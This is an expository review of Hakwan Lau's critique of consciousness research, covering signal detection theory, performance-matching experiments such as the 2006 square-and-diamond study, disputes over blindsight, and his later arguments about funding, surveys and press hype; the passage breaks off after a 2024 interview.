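# Hakwan Lau's critique of the methods and institutions of consciousness science

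## The 2006 experiment and the 2008 question "Are we studying consciousness yet?"

Hakwan Lau is a neuroscientist at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, where he co-directs the Center for Neuroscience Imaging Research. He studied philosophy and cognitive science at the University of Hong Kong and received his doctorate from Oxford in 2005, according to *Hakwan Lau*, a contributor profile in The Transmitter. His main criticism of his field is that researchers who set out to study consciousness often measure how well a brain processes information rather than whether anyone is having an experience.

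The core of Lau's critique is technical and goes back to a brain-imaging experiment that he and his Oxford mentor Richard Passingham published in 2006, and to a book chapter he published in 2008. He later extended the critique to the field's institutions. *In Consciousness We Trust*, Phillips and Brown's review of Lau's 2022 book of the same name, describes his attacks on a culture of personal stardom and on dependence on a few wealthy donors. He has also criticised claims that various animals and AI systems are conscious.

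### Experience and its neural correlates

Subjective experience is what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel something. In *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco give the example of a person seeing a branch in the road at night. There is something it is like for the person to see the branch, but presumably nothing it is like to be a camera filming it. Philosophers call subjective experience phenomenal consciousness and distinguish it from access consciousness, which concerns a person's ability to use information, for example to reason or act.

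Much of the laboratory work on consciousness follows a plan that Francis Crick and Christof Koch put forward around 1990. They urged their colleagues to set aside the philosophical puzzle for a while and look for the neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given conscious experience. In *Towards the Neuronal Correlates of Consciousness*, Koch called this the fastest way to make measurable progress. Crick and Koch's first candidate was neurons in different brain areas firing in step, 40 to 70 times a second. As Morales and Lau (2020) recount in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, later experimenters found that this rhythm and awareness can each occur without the other.

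Researchers kept using the plan after the rhythm fell out of favor. An experimenter repeatedly shows people something at the edge of visibility and asks after each showing whether they saw it. The experimenter then subtracts the brain activity on "unseen" trials from the activity on "seen" trials and treats the difference as a candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness. Experimenters reach the edge of visibility in several ways. In masking, a second image appears so soon before or after the first that it makes the first hard to see. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and the person sees the two alternately. The experimenter can also make the stimulus so faint that people detect it about half the time.

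Blindsight gives a reason to worry about that subtraction. Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that patients with damage to the back of the brain could point to a light, when asked to guess, in a part of their visual field where they insisted they saw nothing. Weiskrantz and colleagues named the phenomenon, as *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts. Some patients get more than 80% of forced choices right while believing that they are guessing, according to extracts from the 2006 experiment in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006). So a brain can apparently process a stimulus well while the person denies seeing anything.

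*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reviews a rival view, that blindsight is faint conscious vision in patients who are cautious about saying "I saw it". The main evidence for this view is that blindsight seems to vanish when patients can choose among four grades of visibility instead of two.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

A person's caution and a person's eyesight both affect how often they say "yes, I saw it", and researchers use signal detection theory to pull the two apart. The theory supposes that every stimulus produces an internal response in the observer, and that this response varies from trial to trial because nervous systems are noisy. Over many trials the responses to a light form one bell curve. The responses to darkness form another, lower down the scale, and the two overlap. The observer answers "yes" whenever the response passes a threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity,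 written d′, is the distance between the two curves in units of their noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a "yes" when the light was present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it was absent. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that someone says "yes" on 84% of the trials with a light and on 16% of the trials without one. The z values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is 2. Now the experimenter asks for more caution, and the same person says "yes" on 50% of the light trials and 2.3% of the dark ones. The z values are 0 and about −2, and d′ is again 2. The person's vision is as good as it was. Only the criterion has moved, and reports of seeing the light have dropped from 84% to 50%. (The plain percentage of correct answers would drop too, from 84 to about 74 if half the trials had a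 light, which is a good reason to prefer d′.)

When the task is to tell two shapes apart, the model needs a middle criterion for choosing between the shapes and an outer criterion on each side. The person says "seen" if the response lands beyond either outer criterion. Even in a model this simple, reported awareness can change while performance stays the same, as an example in the chapter by Morales and colleagues shows. In condition A, the two shapes produce responses centred on −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1. In condition B, the centres are −2 and +2 and the standard deviation is 2. Since d′ is 2 in both conditions, the person gets about 84% right in both. Morales and colleagues treat high confidence as a rough stand-in for awareness. If the person claims high confidence whenever the response goes beyond −2 or +2, the normal curve gives about 16% confident answers in condition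 A and about 52% in condition B.

In the same example, condition B has twice as much signal and twice as much noise as condition A, so d′ is equal even though the levels of both differ.

### The performance confound

Lau's argument starts from an ordinary fact about experiments: when people see a thing clearly, they usually also answer questions about it correctly.

In a masking experiment, again with invented figures, people shown a target with a gentle mask report seeing it on most trials and name it correctly 90% of the time. With a harsh mask, they mostly report seeing nothing and are right 55% of the time, where blind guessing would give 50%. The experimenter subtracts the second set of scans from the first and finds a dozen regions that are busier with the gentle mask. Some of them may have to do with experience. But the brain was also much better at telling shapes apart with the gentle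 mask, and regions that are busier for that reason may show up in the subtraction too. The experimenter can't tell from these data which regions are which, and may have found the neural correlates of perception in general, much of which goes on without awareness.

Suppose a second experimenter finds two masks with which people get 75% right, but say "seen" more often with one than with the other. The brain regions that tell shapes apart should be about equally active in both conditions, so their activity cancels out when the two are compared. Any remaining difference in brain activity is more likely to reflect experience. Equal performance should also mean roughly equal mental effort and memory load, which are hard to measure directly.

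Very few experiments look like the second one. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, point out that performance usually differs wherever reports of awareness differ. This is true of most detection and discrimination tasks, and of binocular rivalry, where people are worse at noticing changes in the picture they currently do not see. The digit-masking experiment in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* is typical. As the gap between digit and mask grew from 33 to 66 milliseconds, people's reports went quickly from mostly "not seen" to mostly "seen", and their objective performance followed a similar curve.

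An easier remedy is to discard the errors and compare only correct "seen" trials with correct "unseen" trials, so that accuracy is 100% in both. But some of the correct unseen answers are lucky guesses, made when the brain had processed little of the stimulus. Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim tried to correct for this in 2009. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people said which of four quadrants held a patch of more steeply tilted lines. Guessing gives 25% correct, so they could estimate how many of the correct unseen answers were luck. They then subtracted the contribution of the lucky trials, assuming that brain activity during a lucky guess resembles brain activity during an error.

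Morales and colleagues objected in the 2015 paper that this requires a clean line between stimuli the brain has processed and stimuli it has not. Signal detection theory has no such line. The 2009 results also fit such a line badly, because people sometimes reported seeing the patch but put it in the wrong quadrant, at rates of 11% for short exposures and 3.9% for long ones. Morales and colleagues then simulated 10,000 trials using an artificial brain signal with a known awareness component that they had built in. The 2009 correction barely changed the result and left behind much activity that reflected only the strength of the internal response.

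The simulation assumes that signal detection theory is correct and that brain signals grow in proportion to the internal response. Morales and colleagues admit that little is known about the second assumption for scalp recordings. They offered a better correction, but they advised finding conditions in which performance is actually equal and reports of awareness still differ. Their main example was the 2006 experiment.

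### Squares and diamonds

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Lau and Passingham tried to produce something like blindsight in people with healthy brains. Earlier attempts to produce the full effect in such people had been controversial, so they aimed for a weaker effect they called relative blindsight, in which people do a task equally well under two conditions but report seeing the stimulus more often in one.

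The 2006 experiment used metacontrast masking, in which a target appears briefly, followed by a second figure that fits around its outline without covering it. According to *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli*, suppression is usually strongest when the mask starts roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds after the target, and visibility improves at shorter and longer delays. A plot of accuracy against delay therefore makes a U, and the experimenter can pick a short and a long delay with equal accuracy. Reports of seeing follow a lopsided U, with lower visibility at the short delays, so the two conditions can match in accuracy but differ in reported awareness. Maniscalco and Lau replicated this behavioural effect ten years later in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*.

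On each trial the volunteers saw a square or a diamond on a black background, followed by the mask. They then said which shape it was and whether they had seen it or guessed. Accuracy was very similar at the two key delays, 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds people were more likely to say that they had guessed.

Lau and Passingham measured brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. When they compared the long delay with the short one, only the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (area 46), in the frontal lobe, was significantly more active in the condition with more "seen" reports. Activity in the parietal cortex, further back, did not differ significantly even when they relaxed the statistical threshold. A further analysis indicated that the different timing of the images did not explain the result.

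Lau and Passingham also pooled the trials from both delays and compared correct trials with incorrect ones. This time activity was widespread, over ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortex. It looked much like the frontal and parietal network reported in earlier studies of visual consciousness. They inferred that some of the parietal activity in those studies may have reflected good performance, which had risen and fallen along with awareness.

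Morales and colleagues, including Lau, called the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledged its limits. The rate of "seen" reports differed by only about 10% between the two delays, so the scans compare conditions that differ only slightly in awareness. The method also depends on a quirk of metacontrast masking, so it is hard to see how researchers could use it with faint sounds or rival pictures.

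The missing parietal difference should also be interpreted cautiously. Morales and Lau themselves warn against reading much into null results from this sort of scan, because subtracting overall levels of activity can miss subtle patterns. They make this point in defence of the prefrontal cortex, but it applies equally to the parietal cortex. A correlation with area 46 also does not show that anyone needs area 46 to see. Lau and Passingham suggested giving the same task to patients with damage there. The behavioural effect itself is also disputed, since Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, found that it disappeared when they measured performance with a task designed to be free of response bias.

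### The 2008 chapter

In *Are we studying consciousness yet?* (2008), Lau applied the lesson of the 2006 experiment to the whole field. He criticised the behavioural side of the search for neural correlates, namely the tasks that people do in the scanner and the answers that researchers use to decide which trials count as conscious. The chapter appeared in *Frontiers of Consciousness*, a collection that grew out of the Chichele lectures at All Souls College, Oxford.

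Lau conceded a fair amount to Crick and Koch, but he questioned whether the experiments had been finding correlates of consciousness in the first place. He left aside the dispute over whether correlates could explain consciousness. Many authors had objected that a list of correlates would never add up to an explanation, and defenders of the programme had replied that correlates are a sensible first step with a problem this complex. In the abstract of *Are we studying consciousness yet?*, Lau wrote that researchers, including himself, had sometimes missed perceptual consciousness itself "in hoping to sidestep the difficult conceptual issues".

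This charge is awkward for the programme, because the attraction of looking for correlates was that researchers could do it without settling what consciousness is. Lau argues that choosing a task already commits them to a view on that question. An experimenter who compares a condition in which subjects are 90% correct with one in which they are 55% correct has in effect decided either that the difference in performance does not matter or that it is the thing to be explained. Lau and his co-authors have since restated the argument, describing the same faulty designs set out above, in which stimulation, attention or performance changes together with awareness. Morales and Lau cite the 2008 chapter on how hard it is to hold all of these equal.

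They object in particular to the common practice of treating chance performance as proof that a person was unaware. The practice is appealing because reports depend on the criterion and d′ does not, so a d′ of zero seems to rule out the possibility that the person saw the stimulus but was reluctant to report it. Some researchers go further and treat any d′ above zero as a sign of awareness.

Morales and colleagues, in the chapter on performance matching, answer that awareness and sensitivity can each occur without the other. Someone who is hallucinating has a vivid experience but no sensitivity, since there is no stimulus to discriminate. A blindsight patient has the sensitivity but reports no experience. Artificial systems can also sort images correctly, and Morales and colleagues thought it unlikely that the systems of their day were conscious. Using d′ to measure awareness overrules the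 patient's own account and, in their view, leaves out the subjective side that made consciousness interesting to begin with.

Requiring chance performance in the unaware condition also makes for a bad comparison. When experimenters compare that condition with one in which people see the target plainly, the gap in performance is very large. The confound is then about as bad as it can get, even though they chose the design for its rigour.

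All this assumes that performance is a nuisance to be removed. Phillips and Brown point out that some will reject this assumption, and they compare performance to recognition in the case of fame. Nobody who wanted to know which of two people was more famous would first correct for how often strangers recognise them, because being recognised is a large part of being famous. If processing a stimulus well is likewise part of seeing it consciously, then matching performance removes part of what is being studied. The natural reply is to cite blindsight, in which patients still perform but report no experience. That is a good reply if the patients' reports are accurate, but people who think blindsight is faint conscious vision say they are not.

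## Does matching performance isolate experience? Tests and objections since 2009

Experimenters who accept Lau's argument can look for conditions in which people perform equally well, or let performance vary and correct for it afterwards. Correcting is far easier, which may explain the warm reception of a method that Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim published in 2009. Their method removes lucky guesses from the correct "unseen" trials. Stanislas Dehaene, a consciousness researcher, called their result a "remarkable feat" in 2014, and another laboratory used the method for brain scans. Morales and colleagues mention both facts in a 2015 paper arguing that the method does not work.

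### Correcting for lucky guesses

Unlike signal detection theory, the 2009 correction treats processing as all-or-nothing. If one plots people's hits against their false alarms as they become more or less willing to say "yes", the all-or-nothing model predicts a straight line and signal detection theory predicts a curve. Vision researchers mostly prefer signal detection theory because most plots from visual experiments are curved.

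If signal detection theory is right, the correction can do very little, as the settings of the 2015 simulation show. The simulated observer told two shapes apart with a d′ of 1 and said "seen" when the response was below −2 or above +2. The average strength of the response, ignoring its sign, is then about 2.4 on correct "seen" trials, 0.86 on correct "unseen" trials and 0.61 on wrong "unseen" trials. With two shapes to choose from, the all-or-nothing model implies one lucky guess for every wrong answer, so nearly half of the correct "unseen" trials count as luck. If those trials are removed and each is given the average strength of a wrong answer, 0.61, the average of the rest rises from 0.86 to about 1.1. The "seen" trials still average 2.4, so most of the gap in processing remains. Every "unseen" trial, right or wrong, comes from the weak middle of the scale, so removing some of them cannot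 change the average much. Lamy and colleagues' results were nearly the same with and without the correction.

Morales and colleagues proposed rescaling the recordings instead. The experimenter divides the average internal response on "seen" trials by the average on "unseen" trials, multiplies the "unseen" recording by that ratio (about 2.8 in the calculation above), and subtracts the result from the "seen" recording. Any brain activity that grows in proportion to the internal response should cancel. In the simulations, rescaling removed most of the unwanted activity and left the awareness component they had built in, including when they changed the observer's sensitivity or criterion.

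That success is limited evidence for the method because, as Morales and colleagues acknowledge, the simulated data came from the same assumptions as the method. If awareness changes brain activity in a nonlinear way, both their correction and the older one fail. Even a perfect correction could leave activity that comes from remembering the stimulus or preparing an answer.

### One patient, two visual fields

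In 2011 Persaud and colleagues, including Lau, matched performance directly in a single patient, GY, who had damage to the primary visual cortex that mainly affected the right half of his visual field. They showed him faint stimuli on the good side and stronger ones on the blind side, until he could tell them apart equally well on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side, according to Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* This 40-point gap is much larger than the gap of about 10 points in the 2006 experiment.

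In the scanner, frontal and parietal areas were more active for stimuli on the good side. *A little history goes a long way*, which Lau wrote with Joseph LeDoux and Matthias Michel, cites scans of this kind to support Weiskrantz's older proposal that visual signals may have to reach the prefrontal cortex before a person is aware of them. The parietal result fits less well with the 2006 experiment, where only the prefrontal difference was significant.

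GY also bet money on his answers. He was just as willing to bet on answers for his blind side, but his high bets there predicted less well whether he was right. Michel and Lau infer that he knew he generally did well on that side but could not tell which individual answers were correct.

All this evidence comes from one man, GY. The stimuli used to match performance differed in contrast and fell on opposite sides of his visual field, so awareness was not the only thing that changed between the conditions. Michel and Lau themselves point out that he also has a small lesion in the right parietal cortex whose effects nobody has worked out.

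### The charge of response bias

Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the 2006 experiment and argued that the effect came from the way Lau and Passingham had measured performance and awareness.

A hypothetical case shows how bias could produce such an effect. Suppose that at the long delay an observer has a d′ of 2 but leans towards answering "square". A lean of one standard deviation lowers accuracy from 84% to 74%. At the short delay the observer has no lean and a d′ of 1.3, which also gives 74%. An experimenter who compares only percent correct will think that performance is equal, but the observer sees better at the long delay, so it would not be surprising if they said "seen" more often there.

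Balsdon and Azzopardi therefore used a two-alternative forced-choice task, which largely removes such biases, and the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they varied the criterion for awareness. When they used confidence ratings to derive bias-free measures of both performance and awareness, they found no blindsight of any kind in their healthy observers. Null results call for some caution when the original effect was so small, but these three came from different measures.

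Maniscalco and Lau replicated the pattern in 2016, but this does little to answer Balsdon and Azzopardi, who accept that the pattern occurs and dispute what it means. The paper's comparison of models is more useful. The best-fitting models were hierarchical, with an early stage of processing that determines how well people do the task and a later stage that assesses the early one and determines what they report. Reports can therefore fall while performance holds steady. This suits Lau, who favours theories in which consciousness depends on such a later stage. But a bias in reporting could also arise at a later stage, so the good fit does not show that experience changed.

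Michel and Lau have a bolder reply, which they wrote in defence of blindsight but which also covers the 2006 experiment. They argue that some criteria are part of perception itself. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, and nobody hallucinates a faint elephant as a result. Perhaps sensory activity has to pass a perceptual criterion before there is any experience, whatever the person then decides to say. A shift in that criterion would look like response bias in the data, but it would change what the person sees.

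Michel and Lau have some evidence for this. Jin and Glickfeld, for example, used light to alter the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. This made the mice more or less ready to respond, with little effect on their sensitivity. The alterations came unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have changed their strategy. Michel and Lau also ask what evidence a sceptic would accept. If every criterion effect is response bias by definition, awareness can never differ between two conditions with equal sensitivity, and there is no point in running the experiment.

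That is a fair complaint against anyone who concludes that an effect is only bias because it is a criterion effect. But the reply also limits what Lau's method can show. Michel and Lau accept that a perceptual shift and a mere change in willingness to say "seen" can produce identical answers, so further evidence is needed to tell them apart. When performance is equal but reports differ, the experimenter therefore has a reason to look for a difference in experience, but still has to show that there is one. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) argue in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* that the detection task itself lets decision biases into the measurement.

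### What still differs when performance is equal

Even if the reports are free of bias, the method still has a problem, which a variant of the earlier two-condition example shows. As before, each condition has two shapes, and the observer says "seen" when the response is below −2 or above +2. In this variant, the screen also stays blank on some trials, and the responses to blanks centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

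| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of the responses to the two shapes | −1 and +1 | −1.5 and +1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shape named correctly | 84% | 84% |
| Shape reported as "seen" | 16% | 38% |
| Blank reported as "seen" | 5% | 5% |
| Average strength of response to a shape, ignoring sign | 1.17 | 1.75 |

The observer is equally good at naming the shapes in both conditions but better at detecting them in B. If half the trials were blank, the observer would be right about whether anything was there 56% of the time in A and 67% of the time in B. Morales and colleagues point out in their chapter on performance matching that equal scores on the task the experimenter chose do not guarantee equal scores on other tasks the experimenter could have chosen. They suggest matching performance on a representative task and hoping that performance on the others will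 match too. In this example, it does not match for detection, which is the task closest to reporting that one saw something.

One can take the example further than they do. The average response is 50% stronger in B. In 2015 Morales, Chiang and Lau had told researchers to control for the strength of the internal response, but matching performance does not do that here. A scan comparing A with B might then pick up activity that reflects only a stronger response. A stronger response may be what makes an experience vivid, but that needs a separate argument beyond matching performance.

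How much this damages the 2006 experiment depends on whether the example describes what happened there. Lau's side has some grounds for saying it does not. A response 50% stronger should appear in the brain's visual areas, but Lau and Passingham found a significant difference only in the prefrontal cortex. The hierarchical models also place the difference at a later stage. Still, the earlier caution about null results in the parietal cortex applies to the visual areas too.

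The problem is more pressing for later experiments that followed the example. Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) showed people clouds of moving dots in which a fixed share moved together to the left or right. When there were more dots, people were more confident but no more accurate. The stimulus was also stronger, which the chapter calls "an undesirable confound". Koizumi and colleagues tried another version with tilted stripes, adding evidence for both the right answer and the wrong one while reducing the background noise. This raises confidence without improving accuracy because confidence depends heavily on the evidence for the chosen answer and little on the evidence against it. The overall strength of the image can stay the same, but the image then prompts two opposite responses at once.

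Morales and colleagues concede that some such difference will always remain, because something has to make awareness differ. They propose combining experiments with different flaws, one that holds the stimulus constant while performance varies and another that holds performance constant while the stimulus varies. Brain activity that varies with awareness in both would be a better candidate than activity found in only one. The proposal is sensible, but it means giving up the idea that matching performance is enough, and it could mislead if awareness interacts differently with each flaw.

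They also concede that in most of these experiments people report a middling level of awareness in both conditions. In the striped-pattern study, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 4 was about 2 in one condition and 2.3 in the other. Such a comparison can show what makes an experience clearer. To learn why people have an experience at all, researchers need a condition in which people perform well without one.

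### Looking for blindsight in healthy people

Researchers have had great trouble producing that condition in healthy people, and some of the best evidence of this comes from Lau's own circle. Megan Peters, who trained with Lau, looked for it with him in 2015 using masked striped patches, and they did not find it. In *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020) looked for it with pictures of faces. Emotional faces seemed promising because signals about fear may reach the amygdala by a route that bypasses conscious vision.

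On each trial, 29 online volunteers saw two faces in turn and judged whether each was happy or fearful, though one was always neutral. They also bet on the judgement they trusted more. This removes response bias because they only had to compare the two pictures and never had to say whether they had seen anything. A person with blindsight for emotion would name the emotion better than chance but bet at random. Nobody could name the faintest emotions, at 5% intensity. At 15%, 25% and 75% intensity, the volunteers were right on about 61%, 70% and 90% of trials. Whenever they could name the emotion, their bets also favoured the emotional face, about as much as an ideal observer's would.

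Rajananda and colleagues rightly say that failing to find complete blindsight in healthy people does not prove it impossible, and that their result does not rule out relative blindsight. But the result removes one source of support for Lau's argument. If healthy people who perform above chance always have some access to what they are doing, then only patients can show that good performance is possible without any experience.

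### Is blindsight weak conscious vision?

Ian Phillips, one of the two reviewers of Lau's book, holds that blindsight patients do not show it either, because he takes blindsight to be poor conscious vision. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on both sides. One patient was accurate only on trials where she reported at least a weak experience on a four-step scale. She would have called many of those trials guesses if asked a simple yes-or-no question.

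More recent results point the same way. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* (2026) found that performance and awareness in the blind field were strongly correlated, so the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most participants. However, they reported awareness on fewer than half of the trials even after six months of training. Healthy people under-report too. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) tested people who were busy with a task when an extra line appeared on the screen. As a group, those who said they had noticed nothing still answered questions about the line better than chance, and participants overall were cautious about saying "yes".

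*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) extends this line of thought to relative blindsight. When people rate how well they saw a masked shape, they may consider things that do not help them name it, such as the delay between the shape and the mask. This delay was what differed between the two conditions in 2006. People might have been equally aware of the shape in both conditions but more aware of something else in one of them.

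Michel and Lau do not deny that some patients see something, but they reply that a vague sense of "something there" cannot explain how a patient tells one shape from another. They mention a patient whom Phillips had cited as reporting awareness once she had a suitable scale. She reported it on more than half of the trials but performed at chance in four of the five tasks. This is a good answer for blindsight, but it does not help with the 2006 experiment, where the worry is that people's reports concerned something other than the shape.

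Michel and Lau also argue that general caution cannot explain GY's answers, because a generally cautious man would have bet less on his blind side, and GY did not. Phillips suggests that GY used a stricter criterion on that side only. Michel and Lau reply that healthy people are bad at keeping separate criteria for separate places. They add that when the experimenter alters the contrast or speed of a stimulus within the blind field, patients' reports of awareness change more than their performance does.

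The dispute then concerns detection. In theory, d′ in a forced choice between two presentations should be √2 times d′ in a yes-or-no detection task, so a detection score of 1 predicts a forced-choice score of about 1.4. Azzopardi and Cowey found in the 1990s that this held for GY's good side and for moving stimuli on his blind side. For static stimuli on the blind side, his detection was worse than the formula predicts. Phillips attributes this to an unsteady criterion, which makes detection look worse than it is. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should be unsteady only for static stimuli, given that the moving stimuli were the ones GY sometimes said he was aware of. Their own explanation is that he had no experience of the static stimuli to steady his criterion by. They think it is plausible that he instead had more practice with motion, but say there is no evidence for this so far.

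But if GY really was worse at detecting static stimuli, the 2011 experiment did not match everything it needed to match. Michel and Lau acknowledge that equal discrimination alone "is arguably not enough". The best case of matched performance may therefore have the same flaw as condition B in the table. Their argument now requires only that awareness be much poorer than performance in some patients, not that it be absent. GY's 43% against 3% supports this more modest claim fairly well.

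### Performance as a part of awareness

Phillips and Brown find Lau inconsistent on this evidence. In his book he admits that most studies of unconscious processing cannot rule out weak awareness, either because the reports may be biased or because there are too few data. He then calls two studies of GY relatively promising. One is the betting study. In the other, the experimenters asked GY to name the interval in which a stimulus had *not* appeared, and more often than chance he named the one in which it had. Phillips and Brown do not see why bias and weak awareness should be less of a worry in these studies. Michel and Lau's argument from GY's bets partly answers them for the betting study.

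Their other doubt, that good performance may be part of what consciousness is, does not depend on blindsight being conscious. According to global workspace theory, which Dehaene defends, a stimulus becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, which also improves how the brain processes it. A supporter of the theory can accept that GY discriminates without awareness and still hold that awareness helps everyone else discriminate better. Matching performance would then remove part of the effect of consciousness and leave only whatever small difference does not affect performance on the task. The small differences that Lau's side finds in the prefrontal cortex would be expected on either view.

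Morales and colleagues accept that there is a circularity, since experiments are supposed to decide between theories, but researchers need a theory to know which differences to remove from them. They expect further results to bring the two sides together gradually. Phillips and Brown are less hopeful, and suggest that the problem of measuring experience may be deeper than Lau allows. On that view, the troubles of consciousness science have intellectual causes as well as the social ones Lau describes in his book.

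## Surveys, funding, the press and the charge of pseudoscience, 2016 to 2025

Lau was still hopeful about the field's institutions in *20 years of ASSC*, a report on the 2016 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in Buenos Aires. He thought consciousness might soon become an ordinary topic for neuroscientists, as attention had in the 1980s and 1990s.

The association began in the 1990s as a breakaway from a conference in Tucson, Arizona, that welcomed more speculative ideas. In Buenos Aires, Lau several times heard people dismiss a talk by saying it belonged at Tucson. As a student in 2002 he had looked to senior scholars for direction, but he found that students now wanted data and were less impressed by authority. He asked his colleagues and himself to push their own theories less, both at the meeting and in the press. His practical reason was that American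 funders preferred safe and rigorous projects, and universities tied their posts to mainstream grants. Several American colleagues had told him they kept their students away from the meeting for fear of hurting their careers.

Lau also proposed that a theory be called "established" only when it makes clear predictions that its main rivals do not make and several laboratories have confirmed them. He wanted philosophers to act as referees, because scientists review one another's papers and grant applications and so cannot always risk being blunt.

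Lau already had doubts about integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure, measured by a quantity called phi. Roughly, phi is high when the parts of a system affect one another so much that splitting the system up would destroy much of that structure. One speaker in Buenos Aires showed that brain connectivity is more complex in people who are awake than in people under anaesthesia, which seems to fit IIT. But the complexity was similar whether people's eyes were open or closed. The philosopher Ned Block suggested that IIT might be a theory of cognition rather than of consciousness, and Lau took up the point. People who are awake also think and remember more, so the comparison has much the same confound he had described in 2008.

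### A survey and a count of grants

Two publications followed, with overlapping authors and themes but different data. For *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (2018), Michel, Fleming and colleagues, including Lau, surveyed the opinions of 249 people recruited through social media in January and February 2018. About 80% worked in academia. The team counted 43% as experts because they had attended the association's meeting or published more than five papers on consciousness.

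Most respondents (78%) thought the field was making progress. But 36% thought funding was harder to get than in other parts of neuroscience, and about half said the same of academic jobs. Nearly half (47%) preferred public to private money for the field, against 6% who preferred private money. Other questions asked for direct comparisons:

| Consciousness research compared with | Less favourable answer | More favourable answer |
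|---|---|---|
| Other neuroscience, on rigour | 34% less rigorous | 8% more rigorous |
| Social neuroscience, on rigour | 10% less rigorous | 33% more rigorous |
| Social neuroscience, on funding | 31% harder to get | 6% easier to get |
| Social neuroscience, on jobs | 41% harder to get | 3% easier to get |
| Other science, on popular coverage | 44% less accurate | 5% more accurate |

Michel and colleagues concluded that a reputation for sloppiness could not explain the shortage of money and jobs, because respondents rated social neuroscience as less rigorous but better supplied with both. These ratings are impressions, though, mostly from people interested enough in consciousness to answer a survey about it.

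Respondents also chose the theory they found most promising. Global workspace theory came first overall, with 28%. Among non-experts IIT came first, with 22%, or about 31 people. The team suspected that heavy promotion in the popular press had swayed the non-experts, but accepted that the mathematics might simply have impressed them. The team also acknowledged the risk of selection bias, but argued that it should largely cancel out in comparisons between experts and non-experts. That is true only if social media drew in both groups in the same way. If the non-experts were mostly people who enjoy reading about consciousness in magazines, their preference for IIT may be due more to who answered the survey than to what non-experts in general think.

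The other publication, *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019), is a comment with 58 authors. It cites the survey and adds figures on actual grants. Between 2007 and 2017, 0.25% of European Research Council grants went to projects on consciousness. The proportion at the US National Institutes of Health was a tenth of that. The comment also reports many more job openings in social neuroscience and neuroeconomics, fields that are about as young as consciousness science. Michel, Beck and colleagues suspect that universities avoid hiring people whose work looks unfundable.

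The limited American funding went largely to research on sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Researchers who asked why an awake person sees one thing consciously and not another had more difficulty getting funded, partly because many people believed that colleagues studying attention, memory or perception were already addressing the question. Public money therefore favoured comparisons between states of consciousness, which Lau had called too imprecise to separate experience from cognition. The count may miss some research that scientists labelled differently.

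The comment warned against untestable claims, such as the view that an inactive set of logic gates could be conscious. IIT implies this, although the comment did not name the theory there. The comment's 58 authors included Anil Seth and Lucia Melloni, who later disagreed with Lau about how to deal with IIT.

### An older quarrel over loose claims

Lau had a historical reason to worry about such claims. In *A little history goes a long way*, LeDoux, Michel and Lau argue that consciousness had been excluded from psychology once before, partly because of psychologists' own excesses. By the early 20th century, psychologists often assumed that consciousness lay behind human behaviour, and Darwin's followers explained animal behaviour by attributing human-like emotions to animals. The physiologist David Ferrier had warned against the latter, pointing out that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches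 its foot may be only a reflex. In 1913 John Watson responded to both habits by proposing that psychologists study only stimuli and responses. Behaviourists then kept subjective experience out of experimental psychology for much of the first half of the century.

Medical researchers largely ignored the ban. In the 1930s and 1940s the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake epileptic patients and asked them what they experienced. Later studies of patients with brain damage or brain surgery showed that people can respond sensibly to things they cannot report. The amnesic patient HM could learn new motor skills, such as drawing from a mirror reflection, though he could not form new conscious memories. In another patient, surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. When an experimenter showed the words "stand up" only to his right hemisphere, he stood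 up. When asked why, he said he had needed to stretch. His left hemisphere had produced this answer without receiving the words.

LeDoux, Michel and Lau regard these studies, more than Crick and Koch's papers of the 1990s, as the foundation of today's research. The history also supports Lau's insistence on separating what people can do from what they experience. It is weaker as a warning about the future, because it is only one episode, and in that episode a ban in one discipline did not stop the work in another.

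### Money, the press and jobs

By 2024 Lau had an explanation for what was going wrong, which he gave in an interview with the Swedish science journalist Per Snaprud. According to Snaprud's *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, Lau says that public agencies have put relatively little money into consciousness research, so researchers depend on private foundations set up by wealthy Americans. To keep the donors interested, he says, researchers promote their findings to journalists, who simplify and exaggerate them. The coverage creates false success stories, which lead the people who control funding to invest in bad science. Lau blames this structure more than any individual. He also says that the coverage affects editors' decisions, which in turn affect jobs and peer review.

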